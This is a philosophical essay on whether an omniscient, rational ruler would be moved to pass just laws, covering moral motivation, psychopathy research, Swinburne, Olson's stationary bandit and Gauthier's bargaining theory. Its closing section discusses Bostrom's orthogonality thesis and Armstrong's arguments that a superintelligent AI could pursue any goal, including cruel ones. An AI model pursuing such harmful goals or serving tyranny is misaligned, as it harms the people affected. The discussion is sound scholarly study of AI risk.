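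McDowell and some other virtue theorists hold that a moral belief is sure to motivate only if it belongs to a complete understanding of the situation and of how to live. Two councillors might both believe that it is wrong to evict a widow, but only the one who sees her situation as a virtuous person would is sure to be moved by that belief. On this view, anyone who is not moved has failed to understand something, so an omniscient lawmaker might seem certain to be moved.

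An omniscient lawmaker has this understanding if it consists of truths about the widow and about what the council owes her. But if seeing her situation properly includes caring about her, omniscience doesn't guarantee it. A lawmaker could know everything about the widow without caring about her, just as a blackmailer can know his victim well without caring about him.

One argument for the Humean theory is that if beliefs were enough to motivate, people with the same beliefs should have the same motives, and they don't seem to. Opponents can answer that real people never share all of their beliefs, and that weakness of will or depression can explain the remaining differences. Neither answer applies to omniscient, perfectly rational lawmakers, because they believe all the same truths and nothing interferes with their rationality. If knowledge of justice determines motives by itself, any two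 of them must be equally moved by it. Humeans don't expect this agreement, but we can't observe omniscient lawmakers, so this difference doesn't help us decide between the theories.

Neuroscience may not settle the matter either. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, says that even on a generous reading, studies of how the brain produces action, including in people with Tourette's syndrome, establish only that desires precede normal actions. Many opponents of the Humean theory accept this. They need to deny only that the desire must always come before the moral belief, so further evidence would have to test that claim.

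### The amoralist

The main counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, someone who is apparently rational and strong-willed and makes moral judgments, but is completely indifferent to them. A corrupt judge, for example, might agree that taking bribes is wrong, explain why better than her critics can, and take them without reluctance.

Internalists often reply that such a person doesn't really make moral judgments, but only reports what other people call wrong. Smith compares her to someone blind from birth who names colours correctly with the help of a machine. We might doubt that the blind person has fully mastered colour words, however reliable she is, and Smith thinks we can doubt that the amoralist has mastered moral words for the same reason.

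This reply implies that no omniscient being could be indifferent to justice. Caligula is supposed to know everything and want only to make others suffer. But if his indifference to injustice means that he lacks the concept of it, there are truths about injustice he can't grasp, so he isn't omniscient.

An externalist will answer that Caligula passes every test for understanding the word "unjust", unless caring about injustice counts as one. He can apply the word to laws nobody has thought of yet, and he can correct philosophers who misapply it. The blind person lacks the experience sighted people have when they see red, but it is much less clear that Caligula lacks any information when he looks at a famine. Denying that he has the concept only because he is unmoved seems to assume that internalism is true.

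### Psychopaths

Psychopaths may be real amoralists. They often do serious harm with little guilt, so several psychologists have tested whether they understand that such harm is wrong. If they understand and don't care, that would count against the unrestricted form of internalism. If they don't understand, internalists could say that their lack of motivation goes with their lack of understanding.

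James Blair ran an influential test in 1995 with ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of British secure hospitals. He told them stories about children who broke either a moral rule, such as not hitting others, or a merely conventional one, such as not talking in class. For each story he asked how bad the act was, why it was bad, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Most people, including young children, say that a teacher's permission makes it all right to talk but not to hit.

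The psychopaths did not distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other inmates did. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules like conventional ones, but they treated conventional rules like moral ones, saying that talking in class would be wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they may have been trying to show how well they had learned the rules because they wanted to be released.

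Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) designed a test in which prisoners could no longer look good by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners that other people had judged half of the acts on a list to be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to identify those acts. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

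In a 2018 meta-analysis of studies with more than 4,000 participants, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found that psychopathy had a correlation of about 0.16 with unusual choices in moral dilemmas and about 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people, so the findings don't suggest that psychopaths have a severe deficit in moral judgment.

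These results make it harder to claim that psychopaths are simply ignorant of morality, but they are weak evidence about a perfectly rational lawmaker. Someone can sort acts correctly by knowing what other people condemn, which is how internalists think amoralists do it. The tests also measured judgments, not motives, so they can't show that anyone who judged an act wrong was completely unmoved. And psychopaths are often impulsive and bad at planning, so a defender of the weaker form of internalism can say that their irrationality explains their indifference. Refuting that form would require a perfectly rational person who is indifferent, and psychologists have no such person to test.

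### Motives that other motives outweigh

Even if every omniscient and rational lawmaker has some motive to pass just laws, it may have stronger motives to do something else. A king might feel slightly reluctant to sign an unjust decree but sign it anyway. Premise 3 of the argument for just laws requires a decisive motive, but philosophers usually define internalism without specifying how strong the motive is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers apparently all reject the claim Mackie found in Plato, that moral knowledge overrides every other motive.

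The king need not be weak-willed. Mawson (2002), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection are compatible*, describes Mr A, who wants to leave his wife for Ms B without losing half his assets in a divorce. Mrs A can't swim, and her life insurance would pay for a life of luxury. Mr A knows that murder is wrong and counts this as a reason against it. He considers how strong his desires are and how likely he is to satisfy them, decides that murder is the better option, and calmly pushes Mrs A off their yacht.

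Mawson thinks that Mr A knows that murder is wrong and isn't overcome by desire, but judges that his other reasons outweigh its wrongness. If moral reasons always outweigh all others, Mr A is mistaken. An omniscient Mr A would know this, and if he were also perfectly rational, in the sense of following his strongest reasons, he would leave his wife unharmed on the yacht. But if moral reasons don't always outweigh the others, Mr A might not be mistaken.

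### Swinburne's argument

The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne has developed the most direct argument that an omniscient being would have decisive motives to do good. Bowen (2012), in *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God*, quotes his claim that an omniscient and perfectly free being must, as a matter of logic, be perfectly good. By "perfectly free", Swinburne means free from non-rational influences on the will. Swinburne (2022), in *God’s Moral Goodness*, gives a recent version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

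1. An omniscient being knows which actions are morally good, which are bad, and which are better than others.
2. Believing that an action is morally good involves some motivation to do it, and believing that one action is morally better than another involves more motivation to do the better one.
3. People fail to do what they believe is best, when they have the power to do it, because they give in to non-rational inclinations that they didn't choose.
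4. A perfectly free and all-powerful being has no such inclinations, and nothing can stop it.
5. So it always does the best action, or one of the best if several are equally good.

There might not always be a best action. If stars are good and more stars are better, God could have improved on any number of stars by creating another one. Swinburne says that in such cases God does something good, and that God never does anything bad.

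If the argument works, it applies to lawmaking too, at least if a perfectly free lawmaker can pass any laws it likes and the morally best laws are just. Caligula would then have to be most strongly motivated to choose fair rations simply because he knows they are best.

An earlier version of the argument said that anyone who knows an important action is good has a reason to do it, and that a completely free being acts on such reasons. Martin (1985), in *The Coherence of the Hypothesis of an Omnipotent, Omniscient, Free and Perfectly Evil Being*, objected that "having a reason" can mean two things. If I raise my hand to get a speaker's attention, my reason includes a belief (that raising my hand will get her attention) and an intention (to get it). Someone who knows that an action is obligatory has the belief that would go into a moral reason, but may have no intention to do what is obligatory.

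Martin's example is Jones, who freely kills his brother because he knows it is wrong. Martin admits that we would rarely explain a real murder this way, because murderers usually act from ignorance or irrational impulses and we try to interpret people's intentions charitably. But he thinks we could imagine evidence that would convince us this was Jones's motive, so an omniscient, all-powerful and perfectly evil being is at least possible.

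Swinburne intends step 2 to close this gap between belief and intention. He argues that nobody would have the concept of moral goodness unless believing an action to be good inclined them to do it. This is the internalist reply to the amoralist again, and even if it is correct, it supports only the first half of step 2. The second half is that the strength of a person's motives matches the moral ranking, which is a much stronger claim than internalists usually make. A man might care about both his employer and his mother, and know that he owes more to his mother, yet be keener to please his employer without seeming to lack the concept of moral goodness.

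Swinburne can say that this man is yielding to an inclination he didn't choose, such as a craving for promotion, and that a perfectly free being has no such cravings. But this reply relies mostly on the lawmaker's perfect freedom. Caligula didn't choose his desire to make people suffer, nor did the king choose his love of his clan, so neither of them is free in Swinburne's sense. Swinburne's lawmaker starts with only the goals that its moral knowledge gives it. If knowledge can motivate without a prior desire, this lawmaker will pass good laws, because it has no motives that compete with its moral ones. But if motivation requires a prior desire, as the Humean theory holds, it will do nothing.

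Perfect rationality also doesn't obviously imply perfect freedom. A mother who pays for her daughter's education before a stranger's is not irrational just because she never chose to love her daughter. If unchosen desires are compatible with perfect rationality, then Swinburne's argument doesn't cover every perfectly rational lawmaker, even if it is sound.

### Murphy's objection

In *God is Not Best-Acting*, Murphy (2022) grants for the sake of argument that if there were truths about what God morally ought to do, God would know them and Swinburne's argument would succeed. But he denies that there are any such truths.

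Murphy distinguishes requiring reasons from justifying ones. A rational agent acts on a requiring reason unless there is some reason not to. If a child is drowning in a pond next to me, I need a good reason not to help. A justifying reason only makes an action sensible. A free concert gives me a reason to go out, but I need no excuse for staying at home. Murphy thinks that human welfare gives God only justifying reasons. On this view, God can rationally end a famine for the sake of the hungry, but he can also rationally let it continue for no reason.

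Murphy's main reason for this is that philosophers' explanations of why people must look after one another don't seem to apply to God. Followers of Hobbes point out that people are vulnerable and depend on one another. Followers of Hume appeal to feelings such as sympathy, which a being might lack and still be rational. The Kantian arguments Murphy finds plausible rely on each of us being one person among others, and Aristotelian ones rely on what it is to live well as a human being. God is invulnerable, has no feelings that don't come from reason, is not just one person among others, and isn't human.

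One could hold instead that people have a value that gives every possible rational agent a requiring reason to help them. This would solve the problem, but Murphy calls the view too contentious to take for granted. He finds it especially implausible for God, because he thinks God is the source of everything good about his creatures and it would be strange if their goodness constrained him.

This last consideration doesn't apply to a lawmaker who didn't create its subjects. A human king who became omniscient would still be human, and one person among others, so Murphy's objection does not exempt him. The objection is a more serious problem for a lawmaker very unlike us, such as an omniscient and invulnerable Martian. That lawmaker might know exactly what people owe one another but have no requiring reason to make them provide it. If it passed a law that let one group enslave another, it would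 know that the law was unjust, because the slaves would still not get what the other group owed them.

Murphy's God never intends evil, even as a means, though he may foresee it and make use of it. Murphy compares this to drinking a second cup of coffee late in the day, knowing it will keep you awake. You plan to use the extra hours for paperwork, but you don't drink the coffee in order to stay awake. Similarly, Murphy's God wouldn't burn grain to make people hungry, though he might let it rot, knowing they would go hungry. He refrains from intending evil because it would be an unfitting response to his own goodness, not because he owes anything to the hungry. A lawmaker without that perfection would not have this reason to refrain.

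Swinburne finds it implausible that a perfect being would let its creatures suffer for no good reason. He also argues that responsibility increases with a person's share in causing something. A physician on whom a patient's life almost entirely depends has a stronger obligation to be careful than one whose mistake would probably make no difference. Parents play a small part in causing their children to exist, while God is the whole cause, so God should have a much greater obligation to ensure that the children's lives are good. The comparison is persuasive if God has obligations of this kind at all, which Murphy denies.

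Swinburne (2023) gives a better answer in *Response to Papers Critiquing “God’s Moral Goodness”*. The same general moral principles can apply to everyone and still require different things of different agents. For example, everyone has to keep their agreements, but Murphy has to teach students at Georgetown University because he agreed to, and most people didn't. In the same way, God's power and knowledge could change what morality requires of him without exempting him from it. Swinburne adds that God may impose very serious suffering on children for their own good or for the good of others, which human parents may not do. He thinks only a being on whom our existence depends entirely has this right, so omniscience alone wouldn't give a lawmaker that right.

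Swinburne also says that promoting people's well-being is part of what "morally good" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness* quotes John Stuart Mill making a similar point, that if God's goodness may differ in kind from ours, then perhaps God isn't good. This seems right about what "good" means, and it would be misleading to call an indifferent ruler good. But the ruler might agree that it isn't morally good and still ask what reason it has to be.

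### What an all-powerful ruler could gain by doing wrong

Mawson defends Swinburne's conclusion differently, by asking why people ever fall short of perfect goodness. In *Freedom, human and divine* (2005), he gives the example of a tutor who goes to the pub. The tutor may have taught all the lessons he owes and reasonably want to spend his limited free time on himself. If he misses a lesson he owes, he may have an overwhelming desire for alcohol, have forgotten the appointment, or selfishly prefer the pub.

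Mawson argues that none of these failings could affect God. An omniscient being forgets nothing, a perfectly reasonable one has no overwhelming desires, and an all-powerful one never runs out of time. Mawson rules out selfishness on the grounds that nobody wants to do wrong for its own sake. People do wrong to get something else, and they would avoid it if they could get the same thing innocently. An omniscient and all-powerful being would always know how to do that and be able to.

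This would explain a lot of injustice. A king who forces people to dig a canal might be happy to have it without the forced labour. But if he is omniscient and not all-powerful, he may know that forced labour is the only way to get it. Mawson's argument therefore needs a lawmaker with unlimited power as well as unlimited knowledge.

Martin would deny that nobody wants to do wrong for its own sake, since he describes Jones as wanting to. Mawson can reply that Martin hasn't convincingly described a possible person. But Caligula doesn't need to want wrongdoing as such. He wants other people to suffer, and would want it even if it were right. Even unlimited power gives him no innocent way to get what he wants, because what he wants is their suffering. The same is true of a king who wants to own other people, because he can't own them and leave them free. Mawson could still say that a perfectly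 reasonable being would not have such desires, but he would then need to show that the desires themselves are unreasonable, and a person's knowing that his desires lead to injustice doesn't show that.

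## Whether self-interest would lead a ruler to just laws

A ruler who doesn't care about justice might still pass just laws if they served his interests better than unjust ones. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), says that a sovereign's job is to ensure the people's safety, including the comforts they can earn by honest work, but that he answers for it to God alone. Hobbes relied on self-interest to make kings do this job. He thought most people in power put their private interest first when it conflicts with the public interest, so the public does best when the two coincide. He argued that they coincide in a monarchy because no king can be rich, glorious or secure if his subjects are too poor or weak to fight a war.

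An omniscient king would see this connection better than real kings do. In 1685, Louis XIV withdrew the toleration that his grandfather had granted to French Protestants. Perhaps 200,000 of them left the country, and many took their skills to his rivals. A better-informed king might have continued the toleration out of greed. But Hobbes's argument only gives the king a reason to want productive subjects, so it doesn't rule out slavery, since slaves can be productive.

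Kant went further in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), claiming that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they were intelligent. Every devil needs general laws for his own protection, but would secretly like to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets the devils' selfish inclinations against one another so that in public they behave as if they had none, which makes them good citizens without making them morally good.

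Kant's solution requires many devils. If one of them knew everything and the others could not stop him, he could exempt himself from the laws. This fits the economist Mancur Olson's account of English history. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) argues that no faction was strong enough to dominate the rest after the seventeenth-century civil wars, so in 1689 the factions' leaders settled for a parliament that included them all, with independent judges and a Bill of Rights as insurance against one another. On Olson's theory, a faction able to set up a new autocracy would have gained by doing so.

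### The stationary bandit

Olson also explains why an unchecked ruler might do his subjects some good. Warlords controlled much of China in the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. This preference is puzzling at first, because the bandits left after robbing people, while Feng stayed and kept taxing them.

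Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything he can carry because someone else will rob the same village next month. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out wants the villagers to have something he can take next year, so he replaces plunder with a regular tax that leaves them enough to make work and saving worthwhile. He forbids murder because it reduces the number of taxpayers, and he pays for public works that raise taxable income enough to justify the expense.

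McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, developed this idea into a mathematical model. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose a ruler taxes all output at the rate *t* and spends *G* on irrigation canals, and his country's total output is

*Y* = 80 × (1 − *t*) × √*G*

More canals mean more output, though each one adds less than the last. A higher tax means less output, because people work less. If the ruler spends 100 on canals, a tax of 40% brings in 192, a tax of 50% brings in 200, and a tax of 60% brings in only 192 again. He therefore stops at 50%. (In Diamond and Saez's formula for the top tax rate, this amounts to setting *g* at zero for everybody.)

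He also has to decide how many canals to build. Since he gets half of any additional output, he keeps building until one more unit of spending adds only two units of output, which bring him one unit in tax. This happens when he has spent 100 and output is 400. He collects 200 in tax and keeps 100 after paying for the canals, while his subjects keep 200. If he took a third of output, he would stop building earlier, when one more unit of spending added three units of output.

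A ruler who wanted to maximise output minus the cost of the canals would keep spending on them until the last unit spent added only one unit of output. At the same tax rate, he would spend 400 and output would be 800. His subjects would keep 400 and he would have nothing left. They would do even better if he cut the tax to 25% and spent all the revenue, 225, on canals. Output would then be 900 and they would keep 675, more than three times what the bandit leaves them.

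Olson's stationary bandit limits his theft and builds some canals, but he still takes more and builds less than would be best for his subjects. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and contrasts him with a wolf that preys on elk. The comparison is a good one, although a rancher looks after his cattle for his own benefit and also sends them to slaughter.

A self-interested majority would take less than an autocrat, because its members earn incomes as well as collecting taxes. In one of Olson's examples, an autocrat takes a third of national income, and the last dollar of tax he collects reduces that income by three dollars. His share of the lost income is one dollar, so he breaks even. A majority that earned a third of the country's income would lose that dollar and another dollar of its own earnings, so it would choose a lower tax. McGuire and Olson prove that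 a majority with a large enough share of earnings would redistribute nothing to itself and provide the ideal level of public goods. But the proof is about taxes and public goods, and a majority could tax everyone fairly and still ban a minority's religion.

### A bandit who knows everything

Olson's bandit stops at 50% partly because he doesn't know how much each subject could produce. He taxes what people do produce, so they can pay less by working less. An omniscient ruler would know what each subject could produce, so he could demand a fixed amount from each and punish anyone who fell short. Working less would no longer reduce anyone's bill, so the demand wouldn't discourage work.

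In the canal example, output would then be 80 × √*G*, and the ruler would get all of any increase. He would spend 1,600 on canals, because beyond that point another unit of spending adds less than one unit of output. Output would be 3,200. If his subjects need 200 to survive, he can leave them that and keep the 1,400 that remains after canal spending. The country would have the right number of canals, but the people would have no more than the ignorant bandit left them in an economy one-eighth the size.

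Knowledge could also make slavery more profitable. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers have little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives can't produce enough to make guarding them worthwhile. A ruler who knew about every escape plan would need very few guards.

How long the ruler expects to last also matters. If a mill is worth 1,000 and brings in 50 a year in tax, a king who will reign for another thirty years can collect 1,500 from it, but one with ten years left can collect only 500 and would gain by seizing it. Olson thinks this is one reason autocracies rarely do well economically for more than a generation. The king can promise never to confiscate anything, but no judge can hold him to it, and people who doubt his promise will build fewer mills. An omniscient king knows when he will die, so he could protect property for decades and then seize it at the most profitable moment.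 An immortal king would have less reason to seize it.

All of this assumes that the ruler wants wealth. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao were not maximising profits. Olson himself says that autocrats' appetites for military power, prestige and territory cost their subjects more than palaces do. A ruler with these goals still needs a productive economy, but he will sacrifice part of it to achieve them. Caligula, who wants only other people's suffering, would burn the grain even if a well-fed city paid more tax.

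### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The king who can't convince the miller would be richer if people could trust him. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational people would become trustworthy for this kind of reason. He was responding to Hobbes's fool, who asks why he should keep an agreement when he would gain more by breaking it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an example of Hume's about two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would benefit from the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose their harvests. Suppose they have to decide at the same time whether to help. Each gets 3 if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each farmer therefore does better by refusing, since he gets 4 instead of 3 if the other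 helps, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. So both refuse and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by helping.

Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever is best for her given what others do, so she refuses to help. A constrained maximiser helps only if she expects the other person to help too. If everyone can tell which kind the others are, constrained maximisers help one another and get 3, while straightforward maximisers get 1 because nobody will help them. A selfish person who could choose her own character would therefore choose to be a constrained maximiser.

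Real people are harder to read, so Gauthier assumed only that they are "translucent", which means that others can judge their character better than by guessing. Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. With the farmers' payoffs, their expected results are:

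- Constrained maximiser: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 3*rq*

Constrained and straightforward maximisers each get 1 when nobody helps. A constrained maximiser gets 2 more when she and another constrained maximiser recognise each other, and 1 less when a straightforward maximiser fools her. A straightforward maximiser gets 3 more whenever she fools someone. If half the population is constrained, the chance of mutual recognition (*p*) is 0.8 and the chance of being fooled (*q*) is 0.3, a constrained maximiser can expect 1.65 and a straightforward one 1.45. If *q* rises to 0.5, the constrained maximiser can expect 1.55 and the straightforward one 1.75, so cheating becomes the better strategy.

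One objection in the encyclopedia is that there is no clear reason to expect a player to carry out an intention, even a visible one, if she would benefit from ignoring it. A farmer whose neighbour has already helped with her harvest would do better to stay at home the next day than to return the help. Gauthier thought that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. But if a tyrant threatened to shoot everyone who believed that the earth is round, it could be rational to take a pill that made one believe it is flat, even though the belief itself would still be irrational. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) suggests that one can also argue that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, who are not themselves rational actors.

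Long (2002) argues in *Why Does Justice Have Good Consequences?* that self-interest can't support a stable commitment to justice. Someone who values justice only as a means is committed to dropping it wherever injustice would serve her ends better. If she comes to value it for its own sake, she is no longer acting from self-interest alone. A selfish ruler might in principle turn himself into a just one, but only if doing so served his interests, and his final goals would then have changed.

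Gauthier's argument still explains a good deal about ordinary people, since most of us are poor liars and need other people's help. It applies much less to an omniscient lawmaker whom nobody can challenge.

### A ruler who can get away with it

Hobbes replied to the fool that a man who breaks his agreements can stay in society only if other people misjudge him, and that he can't reasonably count on their mistakes. An omniscient ruler can count on them, because he knows which of his subjects he would fool. For the same reason, *q* isn't an average for him. He can keep his word to everyone who would find him out and punish him, and cheat the others. His subjects are also completely transparent to him, while he may be opaque to them.

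Hobbes also thought that people are roughly equal in power, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. A ruler who knows about every plot before it begins has little to fear from either. Even tyrants who aren't omniscient are safer than one might expect because, as Olson explains, each rebel takes the full risk of rebelling but gets only a tiny share of the benefit. He thinks this is why resolute autocrats from the pharaohs to Saddam Hussein have survived while causing terrible suffering.

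Even a tyrant who is safe from revolt may need people to cooperate willingly. Gauthier tells a story in which slave-owners realise that whips and overseers cost money, and offer to free their slaves if they carry on serving voluntarily. Everyone is better off, but the former slaves soon see no reason to keep a bargain whose terms reflect the force their masters used on them. Gauthier concludes that people will willingly keep only bargains that start from a fairer position. Masters who need willing servants and can't easily go back to using force therefore have a good reason to offer fair terms. A ruler who can use force with almost no expense or effort, or who needs no servants, does not have this reason.

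In work on computer programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the philosopher Peter Danielson proposed an even less generous strategy than Gauthier's, called reciprocal cooperation. It cooperates only with players who would cooperate if it did and refuse if it didn't. This strategy does as well as constrained maximisation against players of either type, but it exploits those who cooperate unconditionally. With the farmers' payoffs, it gets 4 from them, while Gauthier's strategy gets 3. A ruler who followed Danielson's strategy would be, in Rawls's terms, rational but not reasonable, because he would treat people fairly if they would otherwise stop working for him and exploit those who would stay loyal whatever he did.

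### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they can't resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that strictly speaking we would be under no restraint of justice, and they could own nothing that we chose to take. He thought we are plainly in this position towards animals. He added that Europeans had felt so superior to Native Americans that they were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards them, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

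Justice does not seem to disappear in such a case. If the creatures are owed anything because they can think and suffer, they are still owed it even though their weakness makes it easier to deny them. Hume is more persuasive about motives. He expected people to treat the creatures gently only out of humanity, and a purely selfish ruler lacks that motive.

The subjects of an omniscient and invulnerable ruler are all as powerless against him as the creatures Hume imagined, who are too weak to make us feel their resentment, though some subjects have something the ruler wants. In Gauthier's theory, people bargain over the gains they produce by cooperating, so a person who adds nothing to those gains has nothing to bargain with. Gauthier accepted that this leaves animals and people born with severe disabilities outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

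Suppose ten families live in a remote valley. They pay the ruler 30 a year in tax, and the patrols that keep raiders out cost him 40. Olson's bandit protects his subjects because he loses revenue when they die, but this ruler saves 10 a year by withdrawing the patrols. If he then learns that silver under the village would bring in 100 a year, he will evict the families himself, without compensation, because paying them would gain him nothing.

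The evictions could lose the ruler money if other people notice them. A merchant in the capital who hears about them may wonder whether he is next and move his money abroad. If enough merchants did this, the ruler would lose more in tax than he gained in silver, so he would leave the families alone. This is probably why some real governments respect the property of people they don't care about. But an omniscient ruler knows whether the merchants will hear of the evictions and how they will react. If the families speak a different language and the merchants already think of them as thieves, the evictions may even make the merchants feel safer. Whether the families keep their homes then depends on whether the merchants sympathize with them or fear being next.

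### Which just laws would pay

Long thinks it is undeniable that people are generally better off under just conditions, and that murder, robbery and arson usually get the perpetrator into trouble. A selfish, well-informed ruler would agree with much of this. He would punish theft between taxpayers, enforce their contracts, build roads and vaccinate his workforce. He would also tolerate useful religious minorities and abolish any tax that cost him more in lost output than it brought in. Bad rulers often fail to do these things, so better information could make selfish government considerably more just than it has usually been.

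His reasons for these laws depend on how useful people are to him, though, and justice doesn't. If a brilliant engineer murdered a beggar, the ruler would pardon the engineer unless the pardon would encourage murders that hurt him more than losing the engineer would. He would pay pensions if younger people worked harder because they expected to get one, but he would stop if he could do so without anyone noticing. A real dictator may allow some criticism in the newspapers so that he can learn which officials are stealing, but an omniscient one wouldn't need it for that. He also has no reason to give up his share of the country's output, which in the canal example was everything above subsistence.

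Even laws that make a country richer can be unjust. In *Justice, Fairness and Rationality*, Feinberg considers a dictator in a poor country who can end widespread misery sooner by sacrificing the liberties of many of his subjects. He doubts that justice must always take priority, but he treats the case as a real conflict between justice and the general welfare. A selfish ruler who wanted the additional output for warships would sacrifice the same liberties.

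Self-interest would rule out every unjust law only if the ruler could not profit from wronging any subject. This might be true in a country where everyone was productive, nobody worked well under threat, and any mistreatment frightened everybody else. But it isn't true of every possible country, and the example of the ten families in the valley shows that an omniscient ruler can pass an unjust law without misjudging his own interests.

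## The orthogonality thesis: capable agents with any goal

The ruler who evicts ten families for their silver has a common human motive, and even Caligula wants something that a few real people have wanted. An omniscient lawmaker might not resemble a human being at all. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have similarly asked whether a machine that became far more intelligent than people would also become good. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that it would. The best-known argument against this assumption is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) put forward in *The Superintelligent Will*.

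### Bostrom's thesis

The thesis is that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." We can picture these as the two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other, where each point represents a possible agent. Bostrom claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

By "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. His examples include AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks an AI with such a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values. We find such minds hard to imagine because all the intelligent minds we know are so similar. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian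 Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the whole range of possible minds.

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions:

- **Memory.** A very unintelligent system might not have room for a complicated goal. A thermostat can't have the goal of giving every citizen what they are owed.
- **Integration.** A goal may have to be connected to the way an agent makes decisions before it counts as the agent's goal, and this may take processing power and perhaps intelligence. A computer with a copy of the constitution on its hard disk doesn't thereby aim to uphold it.
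- **Self-modification.** An intelligent agent that can change itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

None of these exceptions rules out a highly intelligent agent with a cruel goal.

The thesis is easier to defend if Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, since learning more would then never be enough to give an agent a new final goal. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, in any of three ways:

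- **Overriding desires.** Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh them. A king who believes that an eviction is unjust might feel some reluctance and still want the silver more.
- **Missing beliefs.** An agent might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the beliefs that motivate. A brilliant military planner may have no opinion on whether the war is just.
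- **Alien minds.** It might be possible to build a system that is very good at bringing about a given outcome but has nothing that works like a human belief or desire.

Bostrom deliberately leaves open what a fully rational agent would want. Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom even allows that there may be moral facts that move everybody who fully understands them. His thesis could still hold, because a very intelligent agent might lack the faculty needed to understand them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly limits the thesis to the claim that being very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that an AI will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good.

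### What a critic of the thesis has to claim

Armstrong (2012), in *General purpose intelligence*, defends the slightly narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. These conditions exclude the goal of being stupid, and goals so complex that the agent would need five years to check whether it was achieving them.

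His main strategy is to show how much his opponents have to believe. Suppose someone thinks there could never be a highly intelligent agent whose final goal was to make one ethnic group as miserable as possible. They are then committed to several further claims:

- If a being with unlimited intelligence and resources had this goal, and tried to design a real-world agent that shared it, the being would fail.
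- A human society that badly wanted to build such an agent would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
- No programme of rewards could train an intelligent agent to pursue the goal, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.
- No well-resourced society could pursue the goal effectively itself.

Armstrong considers these claims extraordinarily strong. The last one is especially hard to believe about a cruel goal, since states have organised genocides with great efficiency. It's easier to believe about paperclips, because no human society would stay devoted to them for long. An opponent could instead make the weaker claim that intelligent agents with terrible goals can exist, but that their goals would gradually drift towards better ones.

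Armstrong adds that people have an enormous variety of goals, and that we could presumably build an AI with any goal a human being has had. People also work hard for goals they don't share. If someone holds a gun to an accountant's head, she may do almost anything he asks, and she is no less intelligent for it. An AI could be built similarly, with a simple component that measured progress towards some goal and threatened to erase the intelligent part if progress fell short.

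He distinguishes two ways in which the thesis could fail for machines that people might build. Incompleteness is the claim that some goals are impossible for any superintelligence of human design. Convergence is the claim that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is enough to refute the thesis, but it would do little to reassure someone worried about tyrants, because the impossible goals might all be harmless. Convergence would be reassuring if the agents converged on good goals. But it would have to happen even when the designers had bad goals, knew about the danger of convergence, and did everything they could to prevent it.

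Armstrong also asks us to imagine an Oracle, a superintelligent system that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Anyone could use one to pursue any goal. Caligula could list the laws he might pass, ask how much suffering each would cause, and choose the one that would cause the most. If intelligence has to come with good goals, an Oracle must be impossible to build, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict consequences.

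This is a strong argument about capability, but it is less conclusive about omniscience. If a deep understanding of justice would change Caligula's mind, he could avoid gaining it by never asking the Oracle about justice, but an omniscient Caligula would already know the answers.

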